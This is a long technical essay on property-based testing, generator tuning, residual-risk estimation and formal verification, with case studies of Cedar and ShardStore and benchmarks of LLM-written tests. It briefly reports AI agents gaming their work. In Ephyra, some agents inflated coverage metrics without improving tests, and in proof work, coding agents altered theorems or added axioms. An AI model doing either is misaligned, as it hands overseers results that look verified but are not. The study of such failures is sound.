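**Long call sequences.** Random calls to `push` and `pop` are unlikely to expose a bug in a stack that fails when it holds more than 40 items. If both operations are equally likely, the calls mostly cancel out, and the chance of reaching 41 items within Hypothesis' default limit of 50 calls is less than one in a hundred million. Swarm testing switches off a random selection of operations in each run. Without `pop`, the stack reaches 41 items after 41 calls. If a tool omits `pop` from a quarter of its runs, 100 runs will almost certainly find the bug. Hypothesis uses swarm testing to choose among the rules of a stateful test. If the stack failed at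 60 items, the programmer would still have to raise the 50-call limit to find the bug.

Some size limits are explicit, such as `max_size=50`, and others are a side effect of the generator's design. The list generator in Crowbar, an OCaml testing library, returns an empty list half the time. Otherwise it adds an element and repeats the choice with half the size. On average, at most one list in 64 has more than five elements, because that requires adding an element six times in a row. If the generator stops when the size reaches zero, a starting size of 100 never gives a list longer than seven. In Etna's tests, many of the trees generated by QCheck, another OCaml library, had one or two nodes, while most of the others had several thousand. Keles and colleagues changed both generators before comparing the libraries.

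Hypothesis's guidance is to start with the most general strategy and add limits only if tests slow down substantially, because a slow search is better than one that cannot reach the bug. This is sensible for most tests, but the search-tree experiment shows that the sizes a generator produces most often within its limits also matter.

**Discards.** Filtering for valid search trees keeps mostly small trees, just as filtering for sorted lists keeps mostly short lists. Etna includes two Haskell tools, SmallCheck and LeanCheck, that list inputs systematically instead of generating them randomly. SmallCheck's first thousand binary trees have up to ten nodes, and only 1% are valid search trees. LeanCheck's first thousand have at most four nodes, and 13% are valid.

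A more serious problem arises when the program under test determines which inputs are discarded. The PostgreSQL test that Naziri and colleagues describe discards every query the server rejects. This prevents false alarms from invalid queries, but the test cannot detect a server that wrongly rejects a valid one. Their test of the compiler Clang has the same weakness, because it discards every program that fails to compile. Generating more inputs would not expose these errors, because the test would discard every wrongly rejected input. To detect them, each test would need a separate way to determine which inputs are valid.

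**Symmetric inputs.** A `reverse` function that returns its input unchanged is correct for palindromes, lists that read the same in both directions. Among four-element lists with k possible values per element, 1/k² are palindromes, which is 1% for ten values and 25% for two. Ordinary random lists therefore expose the bug easily. But if a programmer tests `reverse` with a generator written for a palindrome checker, which joins each list to its mirror image, every input is symmetric and the test always passes. A test of a function that swaps a table's rows and columns can miss the same bug if it uses only tables of distances between cities, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A.

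**Hidden behaviour.** A random input can trigger a bug without making the property fail, because the property can only check behaviour that is visible outside the program. For example, the manual for the job scheduler cronie specifies which lines of a configuration file are jobs and which are environment settings, but cronie's output doesn't show how it read a given line. A test that compares the output with the manual therefore can't detect a misread line, however many lines it generates.

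Naziri and colleagues describe how an agent got around this. Because cronie accepts at most 1,000 environment settings, the agent's test writes exactly 1,000 and then adds the line in question. cronie reports an error if it reads the line as a setting and accepts the file if it reads the line as a job. This requires knowing about a limit unrelated to the property. Adding probes that expose the program's internal decisions would be a more general remedy, but it requires access to the program's code, and Naziri and colleagues did not try it.

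### How much a better generator helps

A better generator can make a large difference when p is small but not zero. In Etna, a *task* pairs one planted bug with one property that can detect it. A generator solves the task if it finds the bug within 60 seconds in each of ten attempts. The 167 tasks in the Haskell comparison involve search trees, self-balancing red-black trees and two small typed programming languages.

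For each program, Keles and colleagues wrote a generator by hand that produced only valid inputs. These generators solved all 167 tasks. QuickCheck generators derived automatically from the data types failed on 43. They never found the bug in 29 of those, and found it in only some attempts in the other 14. The one-minute limit was generous compared with a default run of 100 tests, and every task had a property that could detect its bug. So for about a quarter of the tasks, a programmer could have tested a sufficiently strong property for a full minute and seen it pass.

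Listing inputs systematically was sometimes more reliable than generating them at random. LeanCheck solved 82% of the tasks, compared with 74% for the derived QuickCheck generator. Ten of the tasks LeanCheck gained were ones that QuickCheck solved only some of the time. SmallCheck solved only 35%, partly because it moved on to large inputs too early. Surprisingly, it solved 17 more tasks, some almost immediately, when the tests listed keys before trees instead of after them.

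Writing generators by hand takes time, and a generator for correctly typed programs can be a research result in itself. A tool for the Rocq language derives generators from preconditions written in a suitable logical form. On red-black trees, its generator left 10 tasks unsolved, compared with 23 for a generator based only on the data type. Coverage-guided testing was less consistent. On a security problem where valid inputs are extremely rare, it found about 30 of the bugs in at least one of ten attempts, but fewer than ten of them in all ten.

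Tjoa, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Random Generators*, keep the generator's structure and adjust its weights. The weights have a considerable effect on the search for the quicksort bug. If a list generator adds another element with probability c and otherwise stops, the average number of pairs in a list is (c/(1 − c))², and each pair of integers from 1 to 10,000 matches with probability 1/10,000:

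| Chance of adding another element | Average pairs per list | Lists with a repeat | Chance that 100 lists reveal the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 4/5 | 16 | 0.16% | 15% |

Good weights are hard to find by hand even in small examples. Suppose a generator chooses between the groups {a, b, c} and {c, d, e}, then picks a letter from that group. To make all five letters equally common, it has to pick c half as often as each of the other letters within a group, because c appears in both groups.

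Tjoa and colleagues' system, Loaded Dice, solves such problems automatically. The programmer leaves the weights as unknowns and specifies a goal, such as a particular distribution of tree heights. The system derives a formula for the probability of each outcome in terms of the weights. It then repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the goal and adjusts the weights. If the programmer has no particular distribution in mind, the goal can be valid outputs with high entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. For one generator of small programs, 66% of the outputs were initially invalid and another 25% had the simplest type. After tuning, neither invalid programs nor programs of any single type made up more than 0.5% of the outputs.

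On three of Etna's workloads, generators tuned this way found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times as fast as the untuned versions. Tuning took three to eight minutes, which is worthwhile for a test that runs after every change. If a similar method made repeated values seven times as common in lists of ten integers from 1 to 10,000, the chance of finding the quicksort bug in 100 lists would rise from 36% to 96%.

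Entropy would be the wrong goal for that bug, however. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy over those lists, but it produces a repeat only 0.45% of the time. Tjoa and colleagues also had to stop the system from choosing extreme weights, because it otherwise reduced the risk of invalid inputs by avoiding diverse ones. For a handwritten generator, favouring smaller programs exposed bugs about twice as fast, mostly because each input took less time to generate, although it produced fewer distinct valid inputs.

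Agents can now write and improve generators too. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) had agents adjust generators to increase code coverage and measures of variety, while a separate check ran 10,000 inputs to confirm that they were valid. The project found 349 bugs in 14 open-source systems. But some agents raised the measurements without making the tests better at finding bugs, and Keles calls preventing this an open problem.

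### Estimating the risk that remains

The 3/n bound uses only the number of passes, but researchers have also tried to use what the inputs did. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats testing like an ecologist's survey of a forest, where each newly reached piece of code counts as a new species. If the last few thousand inputs reached no new code, the next one is unlikely to either.

The standard estimate of how often new inputs will reach new code comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed the method while breaking German naval codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If s pieces of code have each run for only one of n inputs, the estimated rate is s/n. With 1,000 inputs and five such pieces, it is 0.5%. Code that only one input reached was nearly missed, so many such pieces suggest that more code is still unseen.

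Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define the residual risk as the probability that the next input reveals a bug, given that none has so far. They relate it to two other quantities:

> residual risk ≤ probability that the next input reaches new code ≤ expected number of new pieces of code

The Good–Turing formula divides the number of pieces of code seen only once by the number of inputs. The result can be far too high as a bound on the probability that the next input reaches new code. In an example from Lee and Böhme, 99 inputs leave four pieces of code seen only once, for an estimate of 0.04. The 100th input enters a rarely used part of the program and reaches more than 1,000 new pieces. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code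 seen only once, and divide that by the total number of inputs. In the example, their estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's.

The first inequality holds for code coverage only if an undiscovered bug cannot appear without new code running. The faulty quicksort breaks this assumption because a repeated integer triggers the bug without running any new lines. After 100 lists of ten different integers, no line has run for only one input, so both estimates are 0. With 10,000 possible integers, the true risk is 0.45%. Recording the full sequence of comparisons instead of the lines makes the estimates far too high. Ten different integers have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each produces a different sequence. A hundred lists almost always give 100 sequences seen once, so both estimates are 100%. The cruder bound of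 3/n is more useful here because it makes no assumption about how bugs relate to the code that runs.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) casts more doubt on such statistics in general. It argues that running a fuzzer for 300 hours without finding a vulnerability provides little or no evidence about how many remain. One reason is that methods from ecology require independent samples. This objection applies more to coverage-guided tools, which build new inputs from old ones, than to a simple generator that draws each input afresh. But even independent draws only support conclusions about the distribution the generator samples from.

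Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas avoid that limitation by applying the same formula to users of a test version, where n is the number of times they ran into a bug and s is the number of bugs that came up exactly once. Runtime contracts could supply some of this data, since they record which real calls failed. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the estimated share belonging to unseen bugs averaged 8.1%, slightly above the true average of 7.7%. The estimate, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound, is one only on average. It was below the true value in 43% of the simulated samples, so a team that wants a dependable limit would have to add a margin.

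## What a static proof adds and what it costs

After 10,000 passing inputs, the quicksort bug could still affect 0.03% of the lists a generator draws, and a generator that never repeats an element could run forever without finding it. A static proof removes this doubt because it doesn't sample the domain. If someone changes `>` to `>=` in the faulty quicksort and proves that the new version meets the two-part postcondition, the proof covers every finite list of integers, including lists far longer than any generator would draw.

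Other doubts remain. The table shows what could still be wrong after each check has passed:

| Possible fault | Random tests passed | Contract passed on every call so far | Proof succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result for a rare input | Possible | Possible, until a call supplies that input | Ruled out |
| Endless loop for a rare input | Possible | Possible | Ruled out, if the proof covers termination |
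| Postcondition too weak | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Fault in the compiler or a library | Possible, but more runs may reveal it | Possible, but more calls may reveal it | Possible, unless the proof covers them too |

### The steps of the quicksort proof

The proof works by induction on the length of the list. It assumes that `quicksort` meets its postcondition for every list with fewer than n elements and shows that it then does so for n elements. The empty list is trivial. For any other list, `smaller` and `larger` contain only elements of `rest`, which has n − 1 elements, so the assumption applies to both recursive calls. Since the lists keep getting shorter, the function must also finish. Four facts remain:

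1. Every element of `rest` goes into exactly one of the two groups.
2. Everything in `smaller` is below the pivot, and everything in `larger` is at or above it.
3. This is still true after the recursive calls, because a permutation has the same elements.
4. Joining two ordered lists with the pivot between them gives an ordered list, provided the elements lie on the correct sides of the pivot.

The third fact uses the permutation half of the postcondition to prove the ordering half. Someone who tried to prove only that the output is ordered would get stuck there, because the fact that a recursive call returns an ordered list doesn't imply that its elements are below the pivot. The faulty quicksort doesn't return a permutation, so proving that its output is ordered would require the weaker claim that every element of the output comes from the input.

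If a loop splits the list, the proof also needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after each step:

```python
smaller, larger = [], []
for i, x in enumerate(rest):
    # Counter(smaller) + Counter(larger) == Counter(rest[:i])
    if x < pivot:
        smaller.append(x)
    else:
        larger.append(x)
```

The invariant holds at the start because all three lists are empty. Each step adds the same element to both sides, and at the end the invariant is the first of the listed facts. The faulty version would have `elif x > pivot` instead of `else`. When x equals the pivot, only the right side gains an element, so the invariant fails. The proof attempt therefore leads to the bug without a test having to generate a list with a repeated element.

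A prover can often do the routine steps itself, but someone has to find the invariant and the right induction hypothesis. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in larger programs, where most steps are routine and a few such discoveries often decide whether the whole proof succeeds.

### What the proof assumes

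A proof is only as good as its specification. If the precondition were that the list has fewer than zero elements, any postcondition would be provable, because no such list exists. A specification that is true but too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because a prover may refute the false one but can prove the weak one without revealing the problem. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, tried to prove 600 conditions drawn from existing programs and found that at least nine were false.

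The proof also applies to the running program only if its model matches the code and its environment. The quicksort proof describes a function with unlimited memory, but Python by default stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls. On a sorted list, the pivot is always the smallest element, so each call removes only one element. `quicksort(list(range(2000)))` would need 2,001 nested calls, so it ends in a `RecursionError`. The proof is still valid for the mathematical function, but a single test on a long sorted list would reveal the crash.

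Ganguly and colleagues reduce this gap for programs in Rust. The tool Aeneas translates each program into Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, and represents overflow and invalid array indexes as explicit failures. To check the translation, they ran the Rust and Lean versions on the same inputs and compared the outputs, so the evidence that the proof applies to the Rust program still comes partly from tests.

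Finally, the checker has to be sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid proof. Lean checks every proof with a small program called its kernel. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) contrasts this with the complex solvers behind tools like Dafny. A small kernel is especially useful when AI writes the proof, because nobody has to trust the AI. The person relying on the proof still has to check that the AI didn't change the theorem or add an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. Yao and colleagues saw coding agents do both.

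Keles reports that random testing found a soundness bug in QED, a tool that proves database queries equivalent. QED stored decimal constants with only 32 bits of precision. At that precision, 0.1 and 0.1000000001 are the same number, so QED could prove two different constants equal.

### Does cheap proof make testing unnecessary?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A proof covers every input in the domain, and tests cover only a sample.
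2. AI can write the proof cheaply.
3. The postcondition describes what the user wants.
4. The proof is about the code that will run.

If all four premises are true and the checker is sound, no valid test of that postcondition can fail, so running one is a waste of time. A defender of this argument can even concede that the third premise is sometimes false, because a property-based test needs a postcondition too, and if both methods use the same one, a proof establishes strictly more about the function.

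The second premise would have seemed far-fetched until recently. VERINA is a set of 189 small programming tasks with specifications in Lean. When its creators introduced it in 2025, the best model they tested proved 4.9% of the tasks in one attempt. In 2026 several systems have finished or nearly finished such benchmarks, while harder ones remain open:

| Benchmark | Contents | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
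| VERINA | 189 small programming tasks | All proved or refuted | Ganguly and colleagues |
| NTP4VC | 600 conditions from C and Why3 programs | 588 proved, 9 refuted | Ganguly and colleagues |
| AEGIS | 2,000 statements about Rust programs translated into Lean | 1,054 proved | Ganguly and colleagues |
| Vero | 43 tasks from whole code repositories | 26 proved | Yao and colleagues |

Other systems have had similar success. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that one of them, VeriStruct, verified 128 of 129 functions in eleven Rust data-structure modules. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that proved every lemma in a library where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. *WybeCoder* (2026) includes a verified heapsort, so the quicksort proof is probably easy to obtain.

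The proofs are also cheap. Yao and colleagues' system proved all 189 VERINA tasks for $245 with one model and $80 with another, or about $1.30 and $0.42 per task. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports average costs of $0.36 and $1.03 per condition on two sets of C programs, plus less than $0.20 for preparation. But proving a condition is only one step in verifying a program, and a large program can have thousands of conditions.

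The premise is weaker for larger programs and stronger postconditions. On Vero, where the proofs depend on definitions spread across a repository, general-purpose coding agents solved at most three of the 43 tasks. On AEGIS, Ganguly and colleagues' prover, given 30 minutes per statement, proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of the explicit contracts, the category closest to a full postcondition. The AEGIS programs are also fairly simple, because the benchmark excludes hash tables and several other common features.

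Yao and colleagues' prices also don't include the work of writing the specification, because every task came with one. When an agent writes code from a short request, deciding what to prove may take more work than proving it.

I find the argument convincing for a pure function with a complete postcondition, like `quicksort`, though a few tests of the deployed version are still worth running. It is much less convincing for a whole system, where the third and fourth premises are harder to satisfy.

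### Cedar: a proved model and a tested program

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about who may do what in an application. A `permit` policy can allow a group to read a file, and a `forbid` policy overrides it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes two versions of the language's core. The first is a short model in Lean. The team proves theorems about this model, for example that a request is always denied if any `forbid` policy applies. The second is the Rust program that customers run.

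The team didn't verify the Rust code directly because the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library and sometimes scaled poorly. Instead, it generates millions of random policies and requests and checks that both versions give the same answer. The Lean model is fast enough for this, with a median of 6 microseconds per request compared with 10 for the Rust code. Random tests also check properties of parts that have no model. Together they found 21 bugs:

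| What the tests checked | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The Rust authorizer, which allows or denies requests, agrees with the model | 6 |
| The Rust validator, which checks policies for type errors, agrees with the model | 4 |
| Printing a policy and parsing it gives the same policy | 6 |
| The same, with the formatter in between | 2 |
| A policy that passes validation never causes a type error | 3 |

A proof about the model could not have found the eight bugs in the parser and formatter, because the model includes neither. Some of the disagreements came from mistakes in the model, which rejected the valid internet address `::`. Another exposed an unclear requirement, because the two versions measured the length of a string differently ("é", for instance, can be one character but two bytes). Either version could have been proved correct under its own definition. The team dropped the feature because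 they decided it would confuse users.

Writing the proofs revealed four other bugs, all in the validator. One made it run forever on inputs so unlikely that random testing had missed them. The proofs take up 5,714 lines, over 80% of them about the validator, for a model of 1,673 lines. Lean's *Test "cedar"* page shows several independent checkers accepting the whole formalization, some in about ten seconds, so a mistake in the checker is an unlikely source of error.

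In 2026, agents using Keles's testing library Ephyra found two more bugs in Cedar. Both were in Rust functions that update the stored users and groups. Disselkoen and colleagues do not list these functions among the components they modelled. In the Cedar 4.11.0 source code, each stored entity keeps a set of its ancestors, meaning every group it belongs to directly or through another group.

The first bug, report #2606, was in `upsert_entities`, which adds or overwrites entities. If one batch contained the same entity twice, the function could keep an outdated ancestor. A user might then still count as a member of a group after leaving it. The developers have fixed it.

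The second, report #2629, is in `add_entities`, which should accept a record identical to one already stored. Suppose Alice belongs to a team and the team belongs to a department. Her stored ancestors are the team and the department, but a new copy of her record lists only the team. The function compares the two sets and rejects the copy as a conflict. If the new record lists both groups as direct parents, the sets match, and the function keeps the old record without her new direct link to the department.

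Neither bug contradicts a theorem about the model. The authorizer can apply every policy correctly and still give the wrong answer if its data about groups is wrong.

### ShardStore: a model without a full proof

Amazon's storage service S3 keeps customers' data on servers that run a program called ShardStore. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) judged full verification impractical because ShardStore has more than 40,000 lines of Rust that change frequently. They still wrote a precise specification, but mostly tested the code against it.

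The specification consists of small reference models, which are only 1% the size of the implementation. For a complicated tree that stores data on disk, the model is an ordinary hash map. The team split correctness into three parts:

- For normal operation, property-based tests run random sequences of calls and check that the program and the model hold the same data.
- For crashes, the model also defines which recent changes the program may lose, and the random sequences include crashes.
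- For simultaneous calls, a model checker explores different orders in which the operations can interleave.

Together, these checks kept 16 issues out of production. They don't cover crashes during simultaneous calls, because the team found no effective automated way to test those cases. The models have stayed current partly because engineers also use them as stand-ins for real components in unit tests, so a new feature usually requires an update to the model. By 2021, engineers who were not specialists in formal methods had written 18% of the model and test code.

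### Random tests inside a proof assistant

Random testing can also save work during a proof. Plausible is a property-based testing tool for Lean. Someone who wants to prove that `quicksort` preserves length can first ask it for a counterexample:

```lean
example (xs : List Int) :
    (quicksort xs).length = xs.length := by plausible
```

For the faulty version, a list such as [0, 0] shows that no proof exists, which could save hours of searching for one. Ganguly and colleagues use Plausible in this way to catch mistakes in specifications before attempting a proof. They count a counterexample only after Lean checks it, and they never treat the absence of one as evidence that the statement is true. Yao and colleagues' system also tests proposed lemmas on random inputs before trying to prove them.

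QuickChick is a similar tool for the proof assistant Rocq, and it can also derive generators from logical definitions. For example, three rules can define a sorted list: the empty list is sorted, a list with one element is sorted, and adding x to the front of a sorted list keeps it sorted if x is at most the first element. A generator can follow these rules to build only sorted lists, so it doesn't have to discard unsorted ones, and a proof can use induction on the same rules.

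### When a proof is worth the cost

Whether a proof is worth writing depends mostly on how much harm a failure could do. A mistake in Cedar's authorizer could expose private data in every application that uses it, which justifies writing several lines of proof for each line of the model. That much work probably isn't justified for an internal report that someone reads every week.

If the domain is small, a program can test every input. A function of two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion inputs, which take 72 minutes to test at a million per second. For two 32-bit numbers, testing every input would take about 585,000 years. A proof is then the only way to cover them all, though random tests may be enough if failures do little harm and any bugs are likely to affect many inputs.

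Proofs suit specifications that rarely change. The definition of sorting has been stable for decades, whereas ShardStore's specification was still changing during development. AI makes it easier to repair a proof after a change, but someone still has to decide what the new version should guarantee.

Some behaviour is also hard to model. Disselkoen and colleagues left the parser out of their model partly because it was unclear what they could prove about it. They still tested that printing a policy and then parsing the result returned the original policy, and that test found six bugs.

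## Whether properties find more bugs than examples

Random tests found 21 bugs in Cedar, but hand-written examples might have found many of the same ones. To compare the two kinds of test, researchers need programs with known faults. Mutation testing makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault such as `>` in place of `>=`, and runs the tests on every copy. A test suite's mutation score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that make at least one test fail.

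### Fifty times as many mutants per test

Ravi and Coblenz collected 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis and wrote a static analysis that sorts their property-based tests into 12 categories. They then ran mutation testing on the test suites of 40 projects. On average, a property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test, which is an example-based test of one small piece of code.

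The most effective kinds of property were tests that look for exceptions, check whether a collection includes something, or check a value's type. These caught over 19 times as many mutants as other kinds. This is surprising, because even the faulty quicksort would pass a type check. One possible explanation is that many mutants are cruder than that bug. Mutation tools often replace a return value with a default such as null, which a type check catches. These tests may also run more code than others. The comparison is between tests of different functions, so it doesn't show that a type check should replace a permutation check.

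The totals for the 40 projects favour unit tests. Canedo reports from the full paper that the tests caught 1,610 mutants altogether, of which unit tests caught 1,365 and properties 467. This implies the following overlap:

| Caught by | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests only | 1,143 | 71% |
| Both | 222 | 14% |
| Properties only | 245 | 15% |

Unit tests caught more mutants in 32 projects and properties in 6, with 2 ties.

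These totals are compatible with the ratio of 50 because the projects have far more unit tests than properties. If the ratio applied directly to the totals, the projects would have about 146 unit tests per property. *Property-Based Testing in the Wild!* (Toth, 2025) found a similar imbalance in seven Java repositories, where properties often made up less than 2% of the tests.

### Does "50 times per test" mean "better"?

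The ratio counts a property as one test, although Hypothesis runs it on 100 inputs by default. At that setting, a property would catch only half as many mutants per input as a unit test. With 20 inputs, it would catch roughly twice as many per input as a unit test, because 76% of the mutants that properties caught needed no more than 20 inputs. Machine time is usually cheap, so this may not matter much. The ratio also doesn't measure the time it takes to write a test, which matters more.

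Properties may also test larger pieces of code. In the corpus that Hypothesis released in April 2026, the average test runs about 30 lines of the user's code, and a long tail of tests run most or all of a program. A test can catch mutants only in code it runs, so a test that runs 30 lines can catch some that a unit test of a three-line function would miss. The corpus has no unit tests, so it can't show how large this difference is.

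The machine time a property needs also varies widely in the corpus. Many tests spend almost no time generating inputs, while many others spend more than half their time on it. Inputs that use more random choices take longer to generate but hardly any longer to test. Liam DeVoe, who built the corpus, found this very surprising and could not yet explain it.

Some of the 50-fold advantage could also come from the code being tested rather than the kind of test, because developers choose where to write properties. In *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people and found that they mostly used properties for components of complex systems. A parser has many conditions to mutate and an obvious round trip to check, whereas a function that returns a configuration setting has neither.

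Finally, using mutants in place of real faults assumes that real faults are mostly small deviations from a correct program, and that tests which catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.5 between mutation scores and the detection of real bugs when results were combined one way, and a weak correlation when they were combined another way. Even a correlation of 0.5 means that the score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in bugs found. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (2026) reports that existing mutation techniques miss many common kinds of Python fault.

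Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. In Etna, Keles and colleagues avoided this by choosing mutants by hand and making sure each one violated part of the specification. Choosing mutants by hand is practical for comparing generators on a few programs, but not for 40 projects.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use the same functions and the same faults, ideally real ones. Whoever writes the properties would have the same specification and the same time (or, for agents, the same number of tokens) as whoever writes the examples. To isolate the effect of random inputs, both kinds of test would also need equally strong assertions, since a property that checks more than an example might find more bugs with the same inputs.

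Canedo's study of an air traffic control simulator at least keeps the code and the mutants fixed:

| Module | Mutants | Caught by properties | Caught by examples | Only by properties | Only by examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding patterns | 46 | 12 | 35 | 0 | 21 |
| Smoothing of a flickering signal | 19 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Angle arithmetic | 50 | 40 | 48 | 0 | 8 |
| Collision avoidance | 264 | 54 | 90 | 2 | 35 |

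The last two columns count duplicate mutants once. Per test, the properties caught between 6 and 33 times as many mutants as the examples, but the two together caught only three more mutants than the examples alone.

The ratio of 33 comes from the angle arithmetic, where the properties added nothing. Many parts of the simulator use angles, so 1,708 example tests run some of this module, often while testing something else. Dividing by all of them makes the average example test look almost useless. The simulator is a hard case for properties, because it already had 3,819 example tests and because some of the properties took their expected values from the code under test. But it shows that properties can do far better per test than examples and still add almost nothing to an existing test suite.

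Glock, Bauer and Pinzger (2025), in *Teralizer*, come closer to isolating the effect of the inputs. Their tool converts existing Java unit tests into properties. Its main example is the absolute value function, which looks like this in Python:

```python
def magnitude(x):
    return x if x >= 0 else -x
```

Suppose a unit test checks that `magnitude(0) == 0`. A mutant that replaces `>=` with `==` passes this test because 0 still takes the first branch. Teralizer follows the original test through the code and records the condition for taking the same path, x ≥ 0, and the formula for the result, x. It then generates a property that draws numbers from 0 upwards and checks that the result equals x. The mutant returns −1 for an input of 1, so the property fails.

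The new test runs the same path with the same kind of assertion, so code coverage cannot distinguish it from the old one. Any increase in the mutation score comes from varying the input. The increase turned out to be small:

| Original tests | Score before | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by a tool, for the EqBench benchmark | 48–52% | Up to 4 points |
| Generated by a tool, for Apache Commons utilities | 57–58% | About 1 point |
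| Written by developers, for Apache Commons utilities | 80.35% | 0.05–0.07 points |

For the developers' tests, this is about one extra mutant in every 1,400 to 2,000.

Teralizer leaves out much of what makes properties useful, so its results don't show that properties are nearly useless. Its inputs always follow the path of the original test, whereas an ordinary generator may reach a branch that nobody thought to test. It also takes the formula for the expected result from the code, so it can detect later changes but not existing bugs. It worked on only 1.7% of 632 real Java projects, mainly because it doesn't support many types of data. Still, the experiment suggests that good example tests already catch most of the faults on the paths they run.

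### Sixteen problems and a tie

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compares property-based and example-based tests on naturally occurring faults in the reference solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. A larger set of tests shows that 21 of these solutions are wrong. The study kept the 16 whose faults involved boundary values, slowness or unusual inputs, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for each.

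Each kind found 11 of the 16 bugs, or 68.75%, and together they found 13, or 81.25%:

| | Examples found it | Examples missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Properties found it | 9 | 2 |
| Properties missed it | 2 | 3 |

With 16 problems, one bug changes the rate by 6.25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 16 is about 44% to 86%, so the tie is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

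The increase to 81.25% is also hard to interpret. A second set of example tests might also have found two more bugs, but the study didn't test this. Tanaka and colleagues sensibly recommend combining the two kinds, but their results don't show that this works better than writing more tests of one kind.

The four bugs that only one kind found are more informative:

- **A slow Fibonacci function.** The property drew numbers up to 100 and the function timed out. The examples stopped at 35.
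- **A function that checks whether all keys in a dictionary have the same case.** It ignored some of the later keys. Random dictionaries with many keys exposed this, and the small examples did not.
- **A function that replaces spaces with underscores.** It returned one underscore for two spaces at the end of the text. An example tested exactly this, but the generator never produced the right string.
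- **A function that returns one of two values depending on whether n is prime.** It was wrong for 0 and negative numbers. The examples included 0, −1 and −7, while every property restricted n to at least 1.

The first and last of these depended on the range of the inputs, not on whether they were random. An example with n = 100 would have exposed the slow function, and a generator that included 0 would have exposed the prime bug.

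The model wrote 468 example tests and 146 properties, so the properties found about three times as many bugs per test despite the tie. The researchers excluded 7 properties (5%) as faulty, compared with 48 example tests (10%). A model can make a mistake when working out the right answer for an example, a step that properties often don't require. Because the researchers removed the faulty tests before measuring, the detection rates don't account for false alarms.

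### PBT-Bench: 365 planted bugs

PBT-Bench, by Jing and colleagues, is much larger, with 100 problems from 40 Python libraries and 365 planted bugs. A language model proposed the bugs and the researchers reviewed them. Each bug violates the library's documentation, passes its existing tests, and is at least two function calls below the public interface. An agent receives the faulty library and its documentation and must write tests.

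To score the tests, the researchers run each test function on the faulty library and then on a copy with one bug removed. If the function fails the first time and passes the second, it has found that bug. A test that fails for some other reason gets no credit, because it still fails with that bug removed. Recall is the share of a problem's bugs that the agent found, averaged over all problems.

Each agent worked with two prompts. In the open-ended one, the task is to write a test that fails on the current library and would pass after a fix. This prompt doesn't mention Hypothesis, and no agent installed it, so all the tests were example-based. The other prompt requires Hypothesis, lists useful kinds of property, and requires at least five test functions that cover everything in the documentation.

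| Model | Open-ended prompt | Hypothesis prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 |
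| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

The differences for GLM, Gemini and DeepSeek could be due to chance. The loss for Grok probably isn't, and Jing and colleagues have no firm explanation for it.

The benchmark favours properties by design. Jing and colleagues selected bugs that a property could expose, which excluded faults such as those in user interfaces and network timing. Every bug also had to get past the existing tests. They dropped problems when two models had found all the bugs in a single run of the baseline setup, which may have removed bugs that examples catch easily. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of the bugs with examples alone, a higher share than six of the nine models found with Hypothesis.

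### Randomness or thoroughness?

Opus 4.8 gained the most from the Hypothesis prompt. With the open-ended prompt, its example tests found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. It usually wrote two test functions and stopped once it had exposed a bug. The open-ended prompt's main instruction is to write "a test" that fails, although it ends with a note to cover as many issues as possible, since there may be several. With the Hypothesis prompt, Opus wrote an average of 22 test functions.

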